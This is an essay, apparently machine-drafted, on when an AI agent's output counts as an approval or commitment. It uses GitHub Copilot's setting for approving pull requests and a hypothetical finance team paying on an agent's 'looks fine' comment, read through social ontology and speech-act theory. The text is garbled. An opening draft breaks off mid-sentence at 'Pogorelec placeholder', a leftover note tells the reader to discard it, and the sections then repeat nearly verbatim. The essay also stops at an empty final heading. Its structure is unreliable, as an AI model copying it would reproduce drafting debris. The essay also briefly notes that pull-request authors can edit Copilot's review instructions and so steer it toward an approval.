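# How an AI agent's output comes to count as an approval, authorization or commitment

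## What it means for a machine's output to count as an approval

An approval is an act that meets a condition an institution has set for something to proceed. Examples include a manager's signature on an expense claim and an engineer's sign-off on a change to a company's software. Until recently, people performed nearly all such acts. AI systems now produce outputs that look just like approvals, and some of these release money, put code into use or bind a company to a customer. Others have no such effect, even when the wording is the same. Why only some outputs have these effects is a question about institutions more than about computers, and philosophers and lawyers worked on versions of it long before it came up for AI.

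The question arises with AI agents, which are systems that use a language model (a program that generates text) to take actions through software tools, with or without a person checking each action. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and its inputs, such as a payment function with an amount and a recipient. Ordinary software around the model then reads the text and runs the tool. The model only produces text, and somebody has to set up the other software to treat that text as an instruction.

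A workflow is the series of steps an organization follows to complete a piece of work, often with the help of software. Some workflows contain gates, which are points where software allows an action only if the record shows that certain conditions hold. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a small gate. GitHub is a company that hosts software projects, and its Copilot coding agent writes changes to code on request. When the agent proposes a change, the project's automated jobs, such as tests, do not start until a human presses an "Approve and run workflows" button. This approval is required because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. The approval step also delays the work, and administrators have been able to turn it off since March 2026.

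### The Copilot approval setting

Programmers who share a project keep its code in a repository. A programmer who wants to change the main copy usually opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes and asks others to review them before anyone merges them. On GitHub, a reviewer can submit a review as "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". Administrators can add a rule that blocks merging until there are enough "Approve" reviews. They can keep such rules in a ruleset, which has a name, a list of the branches (parallel versions of the code) it covers, and an enforcement status that someone must set to "Active" for the rules to apply.

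Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, also reviews pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced in March that it does so as an agent that calls tools, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that it does more than one in five code reviews on the site. A review is not yet an approval, and GitHub's settings also distinguish between the two. Since GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) introduced a separate rule for automatic reviews, a project can have Copilot review every pull request without adding any condition for merging.

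For some time, a Copilot review could not count as an approval. According to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation, Copilot "always leaves a 'Comment' review", which neither counted toward the required approvals nor blocked a merge. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, called Copilot's role "advisory" in its training text *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*.

The rule changed on September 1, 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every Copilot review would carry an "approval assessment", a verdict on whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone "does not count toward merge requirements", but the announcement also introduced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an "Approve" review. According to GitHub's current documentation, that review satisfies the required-approvals rule "the same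 way a teammate's approval would". The feature is still in public preview, so the details may change.

Administrators control the setting at three levels. On GitHub, an enterprise is a customer account that contains organizations, and organizations contain repositories. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to the organizations. Organization administrators can turn approvals on for all or some of their repositories, turn them off for all, or leave the choice to each repository. Repository administrators can turn approvals on or off and can limit them to certain file paths, so that Copilot might approve a change to the documentation but not one to the code that handles payments. None of the options listed for enterprise administrators turns approvals on, so an organization or repository administrator has to do that.

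GitHub also ties each approval to the code as it stood at the time. If anyone adds new commits (saved sets of changes) after Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's, and Copilot has to review the pull request again before it can approve again.

Suppose two companies run the same version of Copilot on the same pull request, each requires one approval, and Copilot's verdict is favourable both times. At the company with the setting off, the verdict is only a comment, and the change remains blocked. At the company with the setting on, the verdict counts as the required approval, and the change can be merged. Copilot is no more reliable at the second company than at the first; the same judgment has a different institutional effect because the companies have different rules. The first company's record shows a "Comment" review and the second's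 an "Approve" review, but the setting also determines which type Copilot submits.

More checking does not add up to an approval either. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reported in November that reviews at the "Balanced" level of effort now use three models, with another model combining their findings. A month later Pogorelec placeholder

 

The draft above breaks off at a malformed source marker, so please discard it. The complete section follows.

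## What it means for a machine's output to count as an approval

An approval is an act that satisfies a condition an institution has set before something may proceed. A manager's signature on an expense claim is an approval, and so is an engineer's sign-off on a change to a company's software. Until recently, people performed nearly all such acts. AI systems now produce outputs that look like approvals, and some of these outputs release money, put code into use or bind a company to a customer. Others have no such effect, though the wording may be the same. Why some outputs have these effects and others don't is a question more about institutions than about computers, and philosophers and lawyers worked on versions of it long before AI.

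The question arises with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model (a program that generates text) that act through software tools, with or without a person checking each action. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and its inputs, such as a payment function with an amount and a recipient. Ordinary software around the model then reads the text and runs the tool. The model only produces text, so somebody has to set up another program to treat that text as an instruction.

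A workflow is the series of steps an organization follows to get a piece of work done, often with software moving the work along. Some workflows contain gates, which are points where software allows an action only if the record shows that certain conditions hold. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a small example. GitHub hosts software projects, and its Copilot coding agent writes changes to code on request. When the agent proposes a change, the project's automated jobs, such as tests, do not start until a human presses an "Approve and run workflows" button, because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval slows the work, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the requirement off.

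### The Copilot approval setting

Programmers who share a project keep its code in a repository. To change the main copy, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes so that others can review them before anyone merges them. On GitHub, a reviewer can submit a review as "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". Administrators can add a required-approvals rule, which blocks merging until there are enough "Approve" reviews. They can keep such rules in what GitHub calls a ruleset, which has a name, a list of the branches (parallel versions of the code) it covers, and an enforcement status that somebody has to set to "Active".

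Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, also reviews pull requests. In March, GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced that Copilot now does this as an agent that calls tools, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that it does more than one in five code reviews on the site. A review is not yet an approval, and GitHub's settings also keep the two separate. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) introduced a separate rule for automatic reviews, so a project can have Copilot review every pull request without adding a condition for merging.

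For some time, a Copilot review could not count as an approval. GitHub stated in an earlier version of its documentation that Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which neither counted toward the required approvals nor blocked a merge. *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, a training text from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, called Copilot's role "advisory".

GitHub changed the rule on September 1, 2026. It announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that every Copilot review would include an "approval assessment", a verdict on whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone "does not count toward merge requirements". GitHub also introduced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an "Approve" review, which satisfies the required-approvals rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's current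 documentation. The feature is still in public preview, so the details may change.

Administrators control the setting at three levels. In GitHub's terms, an enterprise is a customer account that contains organizations, which in turn contain repositories. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to the organizations. Neither option turns approvals on, so an organization or repository administrator has to do that. Organization administrators can turn approvals on for all their repositories or for particular ones, turn them off for all, or leave the choice to each repository. Repository administrators can turn approvals on or off and can limit them to certain file paths, so that Copilot might approve a change to the documentation but not one to the code that handles payments.

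GitHub also ties each approval to the code as it stood at the time. If anyone adds commits (saved sets of changes) after Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's, and Copilot has to review the pull request again before approving it again.

Suppose two companies run the same version of Copilot on the same pull request, each requires one approval, and Copilot's verdict is favourable both times. At the company with the setting off, Copilot submits a "Comment" review, and the change still can't be merged. At the company with the setting on, it submits an "Approve" review, and the change can be merged. Copilot is equally reliable at both companies and has processed the same code. The same judgment has a different institutional effect because the rule is different. The difference in review type is also an effect of the rule, since the setting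 determines which type Copilot submits.

More checking does not turn a review into an approval either. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reported in November that reviews at the "Balanced" level of effort now use three models, with another model combining their findings. In December, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a new tier with eight AI reviewers. Eight reviewers may well catch more bugs than one, but their combined verdict does not count as an approval unless an administrator has turned on the setting that allows it. Reliability is a good reason to turn that setting on, but it does not replace the administrator's decision.

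Human approvals depend on rules in the same way. A person who asks Copilot to write a pull request can press "Approve" on it, but if the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count that one. Someone else has to approve the pull request, however carefully the first person read the code.

### Brute facts, institutional facts and the rules between them

Social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of things like money, marriages and companies, distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts. A brute fact, such as a hand being in the air or a disk storing a certain string of characters, holds whether or not anyone has a rule about it. An institutional fact holds only because of an institution's rules or its members' acceptance.

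A woman at an auction bids £400 by raising her hand. Film of the movement could establish the brute fact that her arm went up, but it could not alone establish the institutional fact that she made a bid, since the same movement at a bus stop hails a bus. In the saleroom, while that lot is on sale, a raised hand counts as a bid, and she owes the money if nobody bids higher.

The American philosopher John Searle expressed rules of this kind in the general form "X counts as Y in context C." He called them constitutive rules because they create a status that would not exist without them. There would be no bids, for example, without some rule about what counts as one. Regulative rules, such as a ban on telephone calls in the saleroom, govern conduct that would exist without them.

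A constitutive rule assigns what Searle calls a status function, which a thing or person can perform only because people accept it as having a certain status. For example, people can buy bread with a banknote only while others accept it as money, because none of its physical properties gives it that function.

Copilot's case fits the formula closely. X is an "Approve" review that Copilot submits, and Y is an approval under the required-approvals rule. C holds when the administrators have turned the setting on, the change stays within the file paths they allow, and nobody has added commits since the review. If any of these conditions fails, Copilot's review may still be favourable, but it does not satisfy the rule.

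GitHub's wording shows how easily regulative and constitutive rules can be confused. Its announcement says administrators can choose which file paths Copilot "is allowed to approve", which sounds like a regulative rule that Copilot might break. Its documentation says they control "which Copilot approvals count toward merge requirements". This is a constitutive rule, under which an approval outside the permitted paths would not count toward those requirements. A programmer will probably see no difference between the two, but someone who has to decide whether such an approval was misconduct or simply void will see one.

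The software case differs from the auction in one respect. An auctioneer has to see the raised hand and take it as a bid, and can ask if in doubt. A gate runs its check automatically, so Copilot's review can work as an approval without anyone thinking of it as one at the time. Theories of institutional facts differ on whether its status as an approval must ultimately depend on people's acceptance.

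Different people can also control an output's status and the judgment behind it. Administrators control the setting that lets Copilot's reviews count as approvals, but Copilot takes its custom instructions for a review from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them. It also lets the author of a pull request edit, in that same pull request, some of the instructions for its review. This leads at worst to bad advice if the setting is off, but may lead to an approval if it is on.

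### Status promotion, open and hidden

Status promotion happens when people or programs start to treat an output that began as information as an approval, an authorization or a commitment. An authorization gives someone a permission or power they lacked, and a commitment places someone under an obligation. The Copilot setting promotes outputs openly, because an administrator with the power to decide turns it on and the reviews remain recognizable as Copilot's. Since November 2026, GitHub has marked these reviews with attribution fields in its programming interface so that other software can tell them apart from a colleague's.

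Promotion is hidden when no one with the power to decide on it did so and the record does not show it. Imagine a busy team with the setting off. Copilot's assessments have been sound for months, so a reviewer who sees a favourable one now presses "Approve" without opening the files. The record shows a human approval. No administrator chose to let Copilot decide, yet its favourable assessment is now enough to get a change approved. A script could have the same effect by checking for a favourable assessment and then approving from an employee's account. The section on code review discusses a startup where approvals went out through a person's account.

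Some organizations have rules against treating a machine's output as an approval. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers in a user guide that Copilot's feedback is advisory and that its comments "do not replace the existing approval process". A manager can cite the guide when a reviewer stops reading the code, but it does little to help the manager find out, because the record looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code carefully.

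Many cases will fall between the open form and the hidden one. For example, a developer who adds an auto-approval script to the repository leaves a record that colleagues can read, though no administrator agreed to the script.

Removing an approval requirement is different from letting a machine's output satisfy it. Administrators who let automated jobs start without a human click have stopped asking for an approval, so no output counts as one. With Copilot's code reviews, the requirement stays in force and a new kind of act satisfies it. Anyone who checks the record later will therefore find an approval there and may give it the same weight as a colleague's.

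All the cases below raise three questions: what confers the status, whose act it is, and who answers for it. The Copilot setting shows that the answers can involve different parties. An administrator's decision, under rules that GitHub wrote, confers the status. The record names Copilot as the reviewer, but Copilot is neither an employee nor a legal person, and the company that uses it may have to treat the approval as its own. The administrator who turned on the setting never saw the change, and the programmer who merged it may have relied on the approval. If the code then does damage, the company can show exactly why the system allowed the merge but may have nobody who can give a reason for letting that change through.

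## What gives an output its status: declaration, acceptance or record

Copilot's reviews count as approvals at some companies because an administrator turned on a setting. Other outputs gain their status without any such decision. In a hypothetical company, policy requires a manager to approve every invoice before the finance team pays it. In January the team gets an AI agent that compares each invoice with the order and adds a comment, usually "looks fine". Managers read the comments and email their approvals, often late. In April two of the six clerks stop waiting and pay as soon as they see "looks fine". By June all six do this, the managers have stopped emailing approvals, and one clerk tells a new colleague to "pay when it says looks fine". Nobody changes the policy, which does not mention the agent. In September a clerk filters the list for "looks fine" and pays the whole batch, including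 an £18,000 invoice for goods that never arrived, though no one had read the agent's comment on it.

An auditor now wants to know whether the invoice was approved, when such comments began to count as approvals, and who made them count. Philosophers of institutions would give her different answers because they disagree about what puts a constitutive rule in force.

### Declaration and recognition

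Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* starts from speech acts, the things people do by speaking. A statement has to match how things already are, while an order or a promise has to get someone to change them. A declaration does both. A chair who says "The meeting is adjourned" makes it true by representing it as true. Searle argues that people create all institutional facts through representations with this double structure, and maintain them with further ones, for example by introducing the president as the president.

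Taken literally, "looks fine" is only a statement, and for the £18,000 invoice it was false. An approval is closer to what Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls an assertive declaration. A court, for example, finds that the defendant did the act and then gives him a new status by pronouncing him guilty. A manager's email likewise assessed an invoice and approved it. The agent supplies only the finding, so if the invoice acquired a status, the people around the agent must have given it one.

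The clerks could have given the agent's comments this status without a rule or set wording. In one of Searle's examples, a group gets into the habit of consulting Sally before making any decision, and by treating her this way its members make her the boss, though no earlier institution gave her the post. The clerks seem to have done something similar.

For Searle, a status differs from a habit because it brings deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorizations, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. Searle once told an audience that being a nerd was not a status of this kind. A student replied that at his high school it was, because everyone expected the class nerd to help others with their homework. The auditor similarly needs to find out whether the clerks thought "looks fine" gave them the right to pay, or only took it as a good sign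 that the invoice was sound. The two clerks who risked relying on the agent in April may have had only a habit. The advice to the new colleague in June is better evidence of a status, because it was about when she was free to pay. On Searle's account, the team probably turned the comments into approvals collectively, around June.

The philosopher Frank Hindriks thinks Searle overestimates the role of language. In *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, he objects that the idea of a declaration behind every status "confuses more than it enlightens". The finance team's case partly supports him. Nobody there declared anything about the agent, but the clerks treated the comment as permission. Calling their conduct an implicit declaration adds little to that description and doesn't help the auditor date the permission.

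### Two rules inside one formula

Searle's "counts as" formula gives the conditions for a status but leaves out what follows from having it. In *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, Hindriks therefore pairs each constitutive rule, which gives the conditions, with a status rule, which gives the consequences. For money in the United States, the constitutive rule is that bills issued by the Federal Reserve are money, and the status rule is that money is a means of exchange. The conditions for being money vary widely between societies, from shells to paper, but the consequences vary much less.

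In the finance team, the status rule is that clerks may pay an approved invoice. The company's constitutive rule is that an invoice counts as approved when a manager approves it. The clerks kept the status rule but began to follow a second constitutive rule, under which an invoice also counts as approved when the agent has written "looks fine". Everything after an approval, from the payment to the ledger entry, went on as before, which helps explain why nobody noticed much of a change.

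Hindriks also argues that a status can exist before anyone has a word for it. He imagines a society in which the first person to occupy a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. Its members have no term for property, but they have a simple form of it because they accept a rule that connects first occupation with that right. If he is correct, the agent's "looks fine" counted as an approval as long as the clerks accepted that they may pay when the agent writes it, even though they never called it an approval. A mere tendency to pay on seeing the words would not be enough, because Hindriks thinks people need concepts of rights and obligations even if they lack the concept of property.

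### Rules that people have reason to follow

None of this explains why the clerks follow the new rule and ignore the written one. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) discusses a familiar case of the same thing. In many American states the official speed limit is 65 mph, but many people drive at between 65 and 75. The police have little reason to stop drivers who are slightly over the limit, and drivers have good reason not to go much faster, so the effective limit is about 75. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same.

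Hindriks and Guala model a simple form of property as a game. Two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one uses it, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. The game has two equilibria, one for each possible user, and the players are identical, so nothing in the game favours either. An outside signal can determine who uses the land, much as a traffic light determines who goes first at a crossing. If the players agree that whoever arrived first uses the land, and each arrives first half the time, they average 1.5 each.

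On this theory, an institution is a rule that describes such a solution and helps people keep to it. Hindriks and Guala also require that the players be able to represent the rule in symbols. They add this requirement to exclude animals such as butterflies, some of which also give way to the first occupant of a patch of sunlight.

The agent's comment could well be a signal of this sort. Clerks and managers both want doubtful invoices checked and no time wasted on the rest. If the comment is "looks fine", the clerk pays without involving the manager. Otherwise, the clerk waits for the manager to look at the invoice. Once everybody expects this, a manager who still approves every invoice wastes time, and a clerk who still waits for her approval gets complaints from suppliers. The arrangement was probably stable by June, without anyone needing to decide on it.

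An equilibrium describes what people do and expect, whereas an approval concerns what they are entitled to do. In the land game, each player's strategy is to use the land if she came first and otherwise to leave it alone. Hindriks and Guala summarize the two strategies in a rule that gives the first occupant "the right to its exclusive use". Searle has objected that no such right follows from the strategies. The speed limit raises the same problem, since a driver fined at 70 mph can't defend herself by pointing out that the police usually don't fine people at that speed. The theory explains well why the clerks paid, and it predicts that they will keep paying until a large enough loss gives the managers a reason to step in, but it is much less helpful in deciding whether the clerks had permission.

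### Grounds and anchors

When the auditor asks who made the comment an approval, she may be asking about two different kinds of fact. *Social Objects Without Intentions* (Epstein, 2013) calls them grounds and anchors. Grounds are the facts that make a particular thing what it is, and anchors are the facts that set the conditions for being that kind of thing. On Searle's simplified rule for dollars, the ground is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued this bill, and the anchor is that Americans collectively accept bills from the Bureau as dollars. In the finance team, the agent supplied the ground when it wrote "looks fine" on the £18,000 invoice. The anchors are whatever the clerks and managers did from April onwards that made those words sufficient for approval.

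The distinction also helps answer the worry that an agent can't approve anything because it doesn't intend to. Epstein points out that only some statuses have an intention among their grounds. Murder requires malice aforethought, but involuntary manslaughter requires no intention to kill. So whether an agent can approve something depends on the condition that people have anchored for approval. If the team's condition is just that the comment reads "looks fine", the agent can meet it whether or not it means anything by the words. If the condition is that somebody has considered the invoice and judged it fit to pay, the agent may well fail to meet it, and the clerk who paid the batch didn't meet it for the agent.

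Epstein's example of the cowrie shell, which many societies have used as money, helps explain how the comment could count even though nobody read it. A treasure hunter in nineteenth-century West Africa could have correctly mapped the shell money lying uncollected at the bottom of the sea. No one had seen those shells or accepted them individually as money. People had accepted a rule that shells of a certain snail were money, and each shell counted because it was of that type. Epstein takes up a similar distinction from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who separates accepting that a particular thing has a status from accepting a general rule that anything meeting certain conditions has it.

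Searle writes that particular institutional facts typically exist as instances of a general institution, and that a promise still binds when everyone is asleep. A review of his book *Making the Social World* might suggest instead that every approval needs its own acceptance, because it attributes to him the view that an institutional fact cannot exist unless a community accepts it as existing. On Searle's own account, an unread "looks fine" can count as an approval, provided the team had accepted a general rule by then. In April, two clerks may still have been deciding case by case whether to trust the agent. If so, an unread comment would not have counted as an approval.

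The accounts differ most over how much acceptance a rule needs. Searle requires at least collective acceptance. Epstein lists possible anchors, from explicit agreement and collective acceptance of the rule, through the intentions of a few individuals whose practice others copy, down to mere regularities in what people do. He doubts that any one kind of anchor is always necessary, though he doesn't claim to prove it. His main evidence is money. Most people who use it could not state the rules that govern it, and economists disagree about what those rules are, so it is hard to see which rule everybody is supposed to have accepted. If he is right, the comments may already have become approvals in May, when most of the clerks had copied the first two but nobody had yet put a rule into words. The auditor would then have to sort that month's payments differently.

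### What a record adds

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris thinks this attention to what people accept is misplaced. In *Documentality*, he proposes the law "Object = Inscribed Act", which means that a social object, such as a debt or a marriage, is an act between at least two people that leaves an inscription on paper, in a computer file or in people's minds. Ferraris and Torrengo (2014) add that these records matter more than the content of people's collective intentions. In *Collective intentionality or documentality?*, Ferraris describes people as mainly receiving rules through documents, not intentionally producing them. The new colleague in June fits this description rather well, because she learns what to do from a column of comments and a history of payments that match them.

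Records also affect how widely a status is recognized. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who observed that in many poor countries people own land without title deeds. Their neighbours recognize them as the owners, but they can't borrow against the land because banks want official proof. Similarly, a team may accept an approval that exists only in its habits, but an auditor will want a record of it.

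It is less clear what act the agent's comment records. The log shows the two words the agent wrote, but a log of temperature readings also contains inscriptions, without any act between two people. The clerk's advice to her new colleague is a better candidate, since it was an act and at least two people remember it. But if memories count as inscriptions, Ferraris's account is close to the ones he wants to replace, because what the clerk and her colleague remember is that a comment makes it all right to pay.

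Ferraris (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, claims that recordings and documents are enough to explain the social world. The finance team is a counterexample, or at least an awkward case. The agent wrote the same words in January, when everybody took them for information, and in September, when the clerks took them for permission. The log can prove when each comment was written, but neither entry shows that the clerks had begun to treat the comment as permission.

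### Whether practice can confer authority

A company lawyer would probably reject most of this. The policy reserves approval to managers, and clerks cannot hand over a power they don't have. On this view, the agent's comments only looked like approvals, even if everyone acted on them, and the September payment lacked authority however many people expected it.

Sally's case does not refute the lawyer, because her group had no boss and no rule for choosing one, whereas the finance team already had a rule that somebody else had made. A rule also does not lapse just because people ignore it. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. No one had tried to enforce it for a long time, but ten ministers still proposed repealing it in May 2010.

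Defenders of custom can reply that formal authority rests on practice too. The managers get their power from the policy, the policy gets its force from the board, and the board gets its power from company law. At some point this chain has to end in what people regularly do and insist on, or it would be hard to explain how anyone came to have authority. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* describes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's theory as one in which legal rules are anchored by regular conformance, standards of behaviour and active criticism by members of the community.

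However, this reply doesn't make every regular practice authoritative, because Hart's list includes criticism as well as conformance. Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, similarly explains obligations as shared prescriptions that people are disposed to monitor and to enforce with blame or punishment. In the finance team, the test would be how others react to a clerk who still insists on a manager's email in July. If her colleagues and managers tell her off for holding up payments, the team has a working standard under which the comment is enough. If they shrug, or privately think she is the only one doing the job properly, the others have probably just got used to a shortcut.

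A different reply appeals to acquiescence, which means letting something go on without objecting when one could. The managers' acquiescence matters more here than the clerks'. If the managers knew that the clerks were paying on "looks fine", could have stopped it and let it run for months, their silence looks a lot like acceptance. Epstein describes a theory by the philosopher Raimo Tuomela that would support this, because it requires only the "operative" members of a structured group to accept a rule. But silence is weak evidence of acceptance. The managers may have stopped sending emails because they thought someone senior had changed the procedure, or because they were busy. And if the policy doesn't let managers pass on their power to approve, whoever controls the policy would also have to go along with the practice.

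The reply from custom shows that practice can sometimes confer authority, but most of the lawyer's objection still holds. A team's practice can create rules about matters the team has the right to settle, but it can't take over someone else's power unless that person, or someone above them, accepts the change. So if the managers knew about the practice and had the right to delegate, the September invoice was plausibly approved under a rule that took hold around June. If they didn't know, the clerks mistook a comment for an approval and paid the invoice. An outsider who relied on the appearance of approval might still have a legal claim, which is a question for the section on contracts.

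### Whether everyone can be mistaken

Everyone on a team can be wrong about whether a particular invoice has been approved. Suppose a display error puts "looks fine" next to invoice 4417 when the agent wrote it about invoice 4471. Everyone believes the agent approved 4417, but under the team's own rule it did not. Accepting a general rule means accepting its conditions, and a whole team can misjudge whether something meets them.

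Everyone could perhaps be wrong about the rule itself, though it is harder to see how. Epstein cites an argument by Petri Ylikoski and Pekka Mäkelä that money could survive even if all its users believed coins were valuable by nature. Searle's view that something is money only if people think it is seems to leave no room for a shared mistake about what counts, but these users would be mistaken only about why coins count as money.

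Now suppose that the clerks and managers all believe the board authorized the agent's comments in the spring, but it did not. Unlike in the previous case, the clerks accept the comments only because they think the board decided the matter. If they learned the truth, they would probably conclude that the invoices had never been approved, rather than that the comments had just stopped counting as approvals. When people treat a rule as valid because a certain body adopted it, they can all be wrong about whether it is valid.

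People can also follow a rule that none of them believes they have. Epstein describes research at an American high school which found that students observed taboos in choosing their partners but had no concept of those taboos. If someone had asked the finance team in July whether an AI was approving payments, they might all sincerely have answered that the managers did that. Searle remarks that statuses tend to work best when people are unaware of them. An auditor will therefore learn more from comparing the times of the agent's comments with the times of the payments than from interviewing the staff.

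## Whose act it is when a machine produces the words

Suppose the auditor decides that "looks fine" counted as an approval by September. Her form also has a box for the approver's name. She could enter the agent, the clerk who paid the £18,000 invoice, one of the managers or the company. If she decides that none of them was the approver, she could conclude that there was no approval after all.

One argument for that last answer is that approving something requires an intention to approve it, or at least being answerable for having approved it. An AI agent has no intentions and can't answer for anything, so nothing it writes is an approval. The same reasoning would rule out promises by an AI agent.

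### Intention and answerability

People often approve things without having each one in mind. A manager who clicks "Approve" on forty invoices in a row has approved all forty, including the one she didn't notice. Courts take a similar view of agreements. *The Phantom Agent*, a legal article on AI and intent by Gervais and Nay, cites the American case Lucy v. Zehmer, in which a farm owner claimed that his written agreement to sell the farm was a joke. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed, whatever he privately meant.

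But Zehmer was capable of meaning it. A defender of the argument can say that an approver must be able to intend an approval, even if she doesn't intend this one. Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes a similar requirement for assertion, the act of stating something as true. Liars assert things they don't believe, so assertion can't require belief, but it plausibly requires the capacity for belief.

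Answerability is a better basis for the argument, because it is much of the reason organizations ask for approvals. An employer can ask the manager why she approved an invoice, and can discipline her or take away her right to approve. But a person can be answerable for words that something else produced. If an assistant stamps the manager's signature on a letter at her request, the manager answers for the letter. So if an AI agent has no intentions and can't answer for anything, the agent is not the approver, but someone else may be.

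### Asserting and promising

Philosophers writing about what machines can do with words have focused mainly on assertion. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to think that chatbots can assert things. First, developers train them to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. Making up a court case in a short story is different from making one up in reply to a legal question, and only the second worries people. Third, much like people who stand by their statements, chatbots give reasons when challenged and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported.

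On the other side, ants that traced a true sentence in the sand would not have asserted it, because they didn't intend to say anything. Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann among the philosophers who deny that language models have intentions or interests. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) focus on sanctions instead. On their view, as Williams and Bayne explain it, a speaker can make assertions only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Chatbots meet the first condition and perhaps, through training on human feedback, the second. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings, which responds to complaints without being punished.

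Williams and Bayne propose a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, and they call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with partial versions of the capacities that assertion needs. In one experiment they cite, researchers found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true.

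Gervais and Nay offer some evidence about whether AI agents have goals. In fifty trials, they asked an agent to build a working server while they introduced problems such as missing software and file permission errors. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, and even when it gave up, it never switched to a different goal. Courts treat such persistence in people as evidence of purpose. The result also casts some doubt on the starting claim of *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), that language models can't understand causal relations. But persisting with a coding task is very different from intending to put someone under an obligation.

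Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that even a full set of belief-like states would not be enough. People pass on knowledge by cooperating, which involves caring about getting things right for the listener. He calls this care a kind of respect and argues that it demands respect in return. We owe language models no such respect, he says, so they can't have it for us. Anyone who thinks we might owe something to AI systems will reject his claim that we owe them no such respect.

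Promising looks harder for a machine than asserting. A listener can check an assertion against the facts, or rely on the source's record, even if nobody takes responsibility for it. A promise puts its maker under an obligation, so the maker has to be able to owe something. If a shop's AI agent writes "You'll have it by Friday or your money back", the agent has no van to deliver the goods and no money to refund, and it may keep no record of the conversation. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2020) adds in *What are Group Speech Acts?* that a promise needs two parties, because the person who receives it can decline it. A customer who accepts this promise is accepting an obligation from the shop, since one from the software would be worthless to her.

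In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz have a similar doubt about apologies. Chatbots routinely produce them but may not be moral agents who can take responsibility. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise by email has been promised anything, now that a machine may have written it. Whether the shop's customer has been promised anything depends on whether the shop stands behind the message.

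An AI agent may well be able to make the assessment involved in an approval, or something close enough to one. But an approval also changes what other people are permitted to do. That change depends on a power that an institution gives to someone, so it makes sense to look for the approver among those who hold that power.

### How one party acts through another

*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) gives the most detailed account of how this works. It describes an owner who gives someone power of attorney to sign the papers for the sale of a house. Although the proxy signs, the owner is the one who sells the house.

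Ludwig's account starts with rules that define a role without specifying what fills it. The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so the players have to settle on the same object, which could be a bottle cap. Ludwig explains status functions in general as the result of such coordination. A status role is a status function held by an agent who has to use her own agency to perform it, as a judge or a spokesperson does. A royal seal has a status function but not a status role, because it isn't an agent. For the roles that matter here, such as judge, Ludwig also requires the holder to accept the role, though someone can be a prisoner of war without accepting that role.

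The principal, meaning the person or organization that the spokesperson speaks for, then authorizes her by appointing her and, in the simplest case, giving her a message. Without this authorization, nobody else's words could commit him, even if they matched his views. When she delivers the message in her role, her utterance acquires a status function of its own, which is to commit the principal as if he had spoken himself. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig notes that the principal may be asleep, or even dead, when she speaks.

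The audience must also understand what kind of exchange it is taking part in, accept spokespersons as a way of conducting it, and know who the spokesperson is. Ludwig's reason is that an announcement has its function only between a speaker and an audience, and many things could serve as one, so both sides have to treat the same thing as the announcement. If a company privately decided that its receptionist's humming at noon would be its official announcement, the humming would not announce anything to anyone.

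The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a police spokeswoman would still be the spokeswoman even if a sexist audience ignored her. Ludwig replies that the relevant community is much larger than one audience and includes everyone who sustains the legal system under which the police chief appointed her. If everyone in a village, including the chief, refused to deal with her and turned to somebody else, she would be the spokeswoman only on paper. Similarly, a company's purchasing agent keeps its status when one supplier refuses to deal with it, but it would have no such status if nobody in the trade accepted such agents.

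### Proxy, stamp or neither

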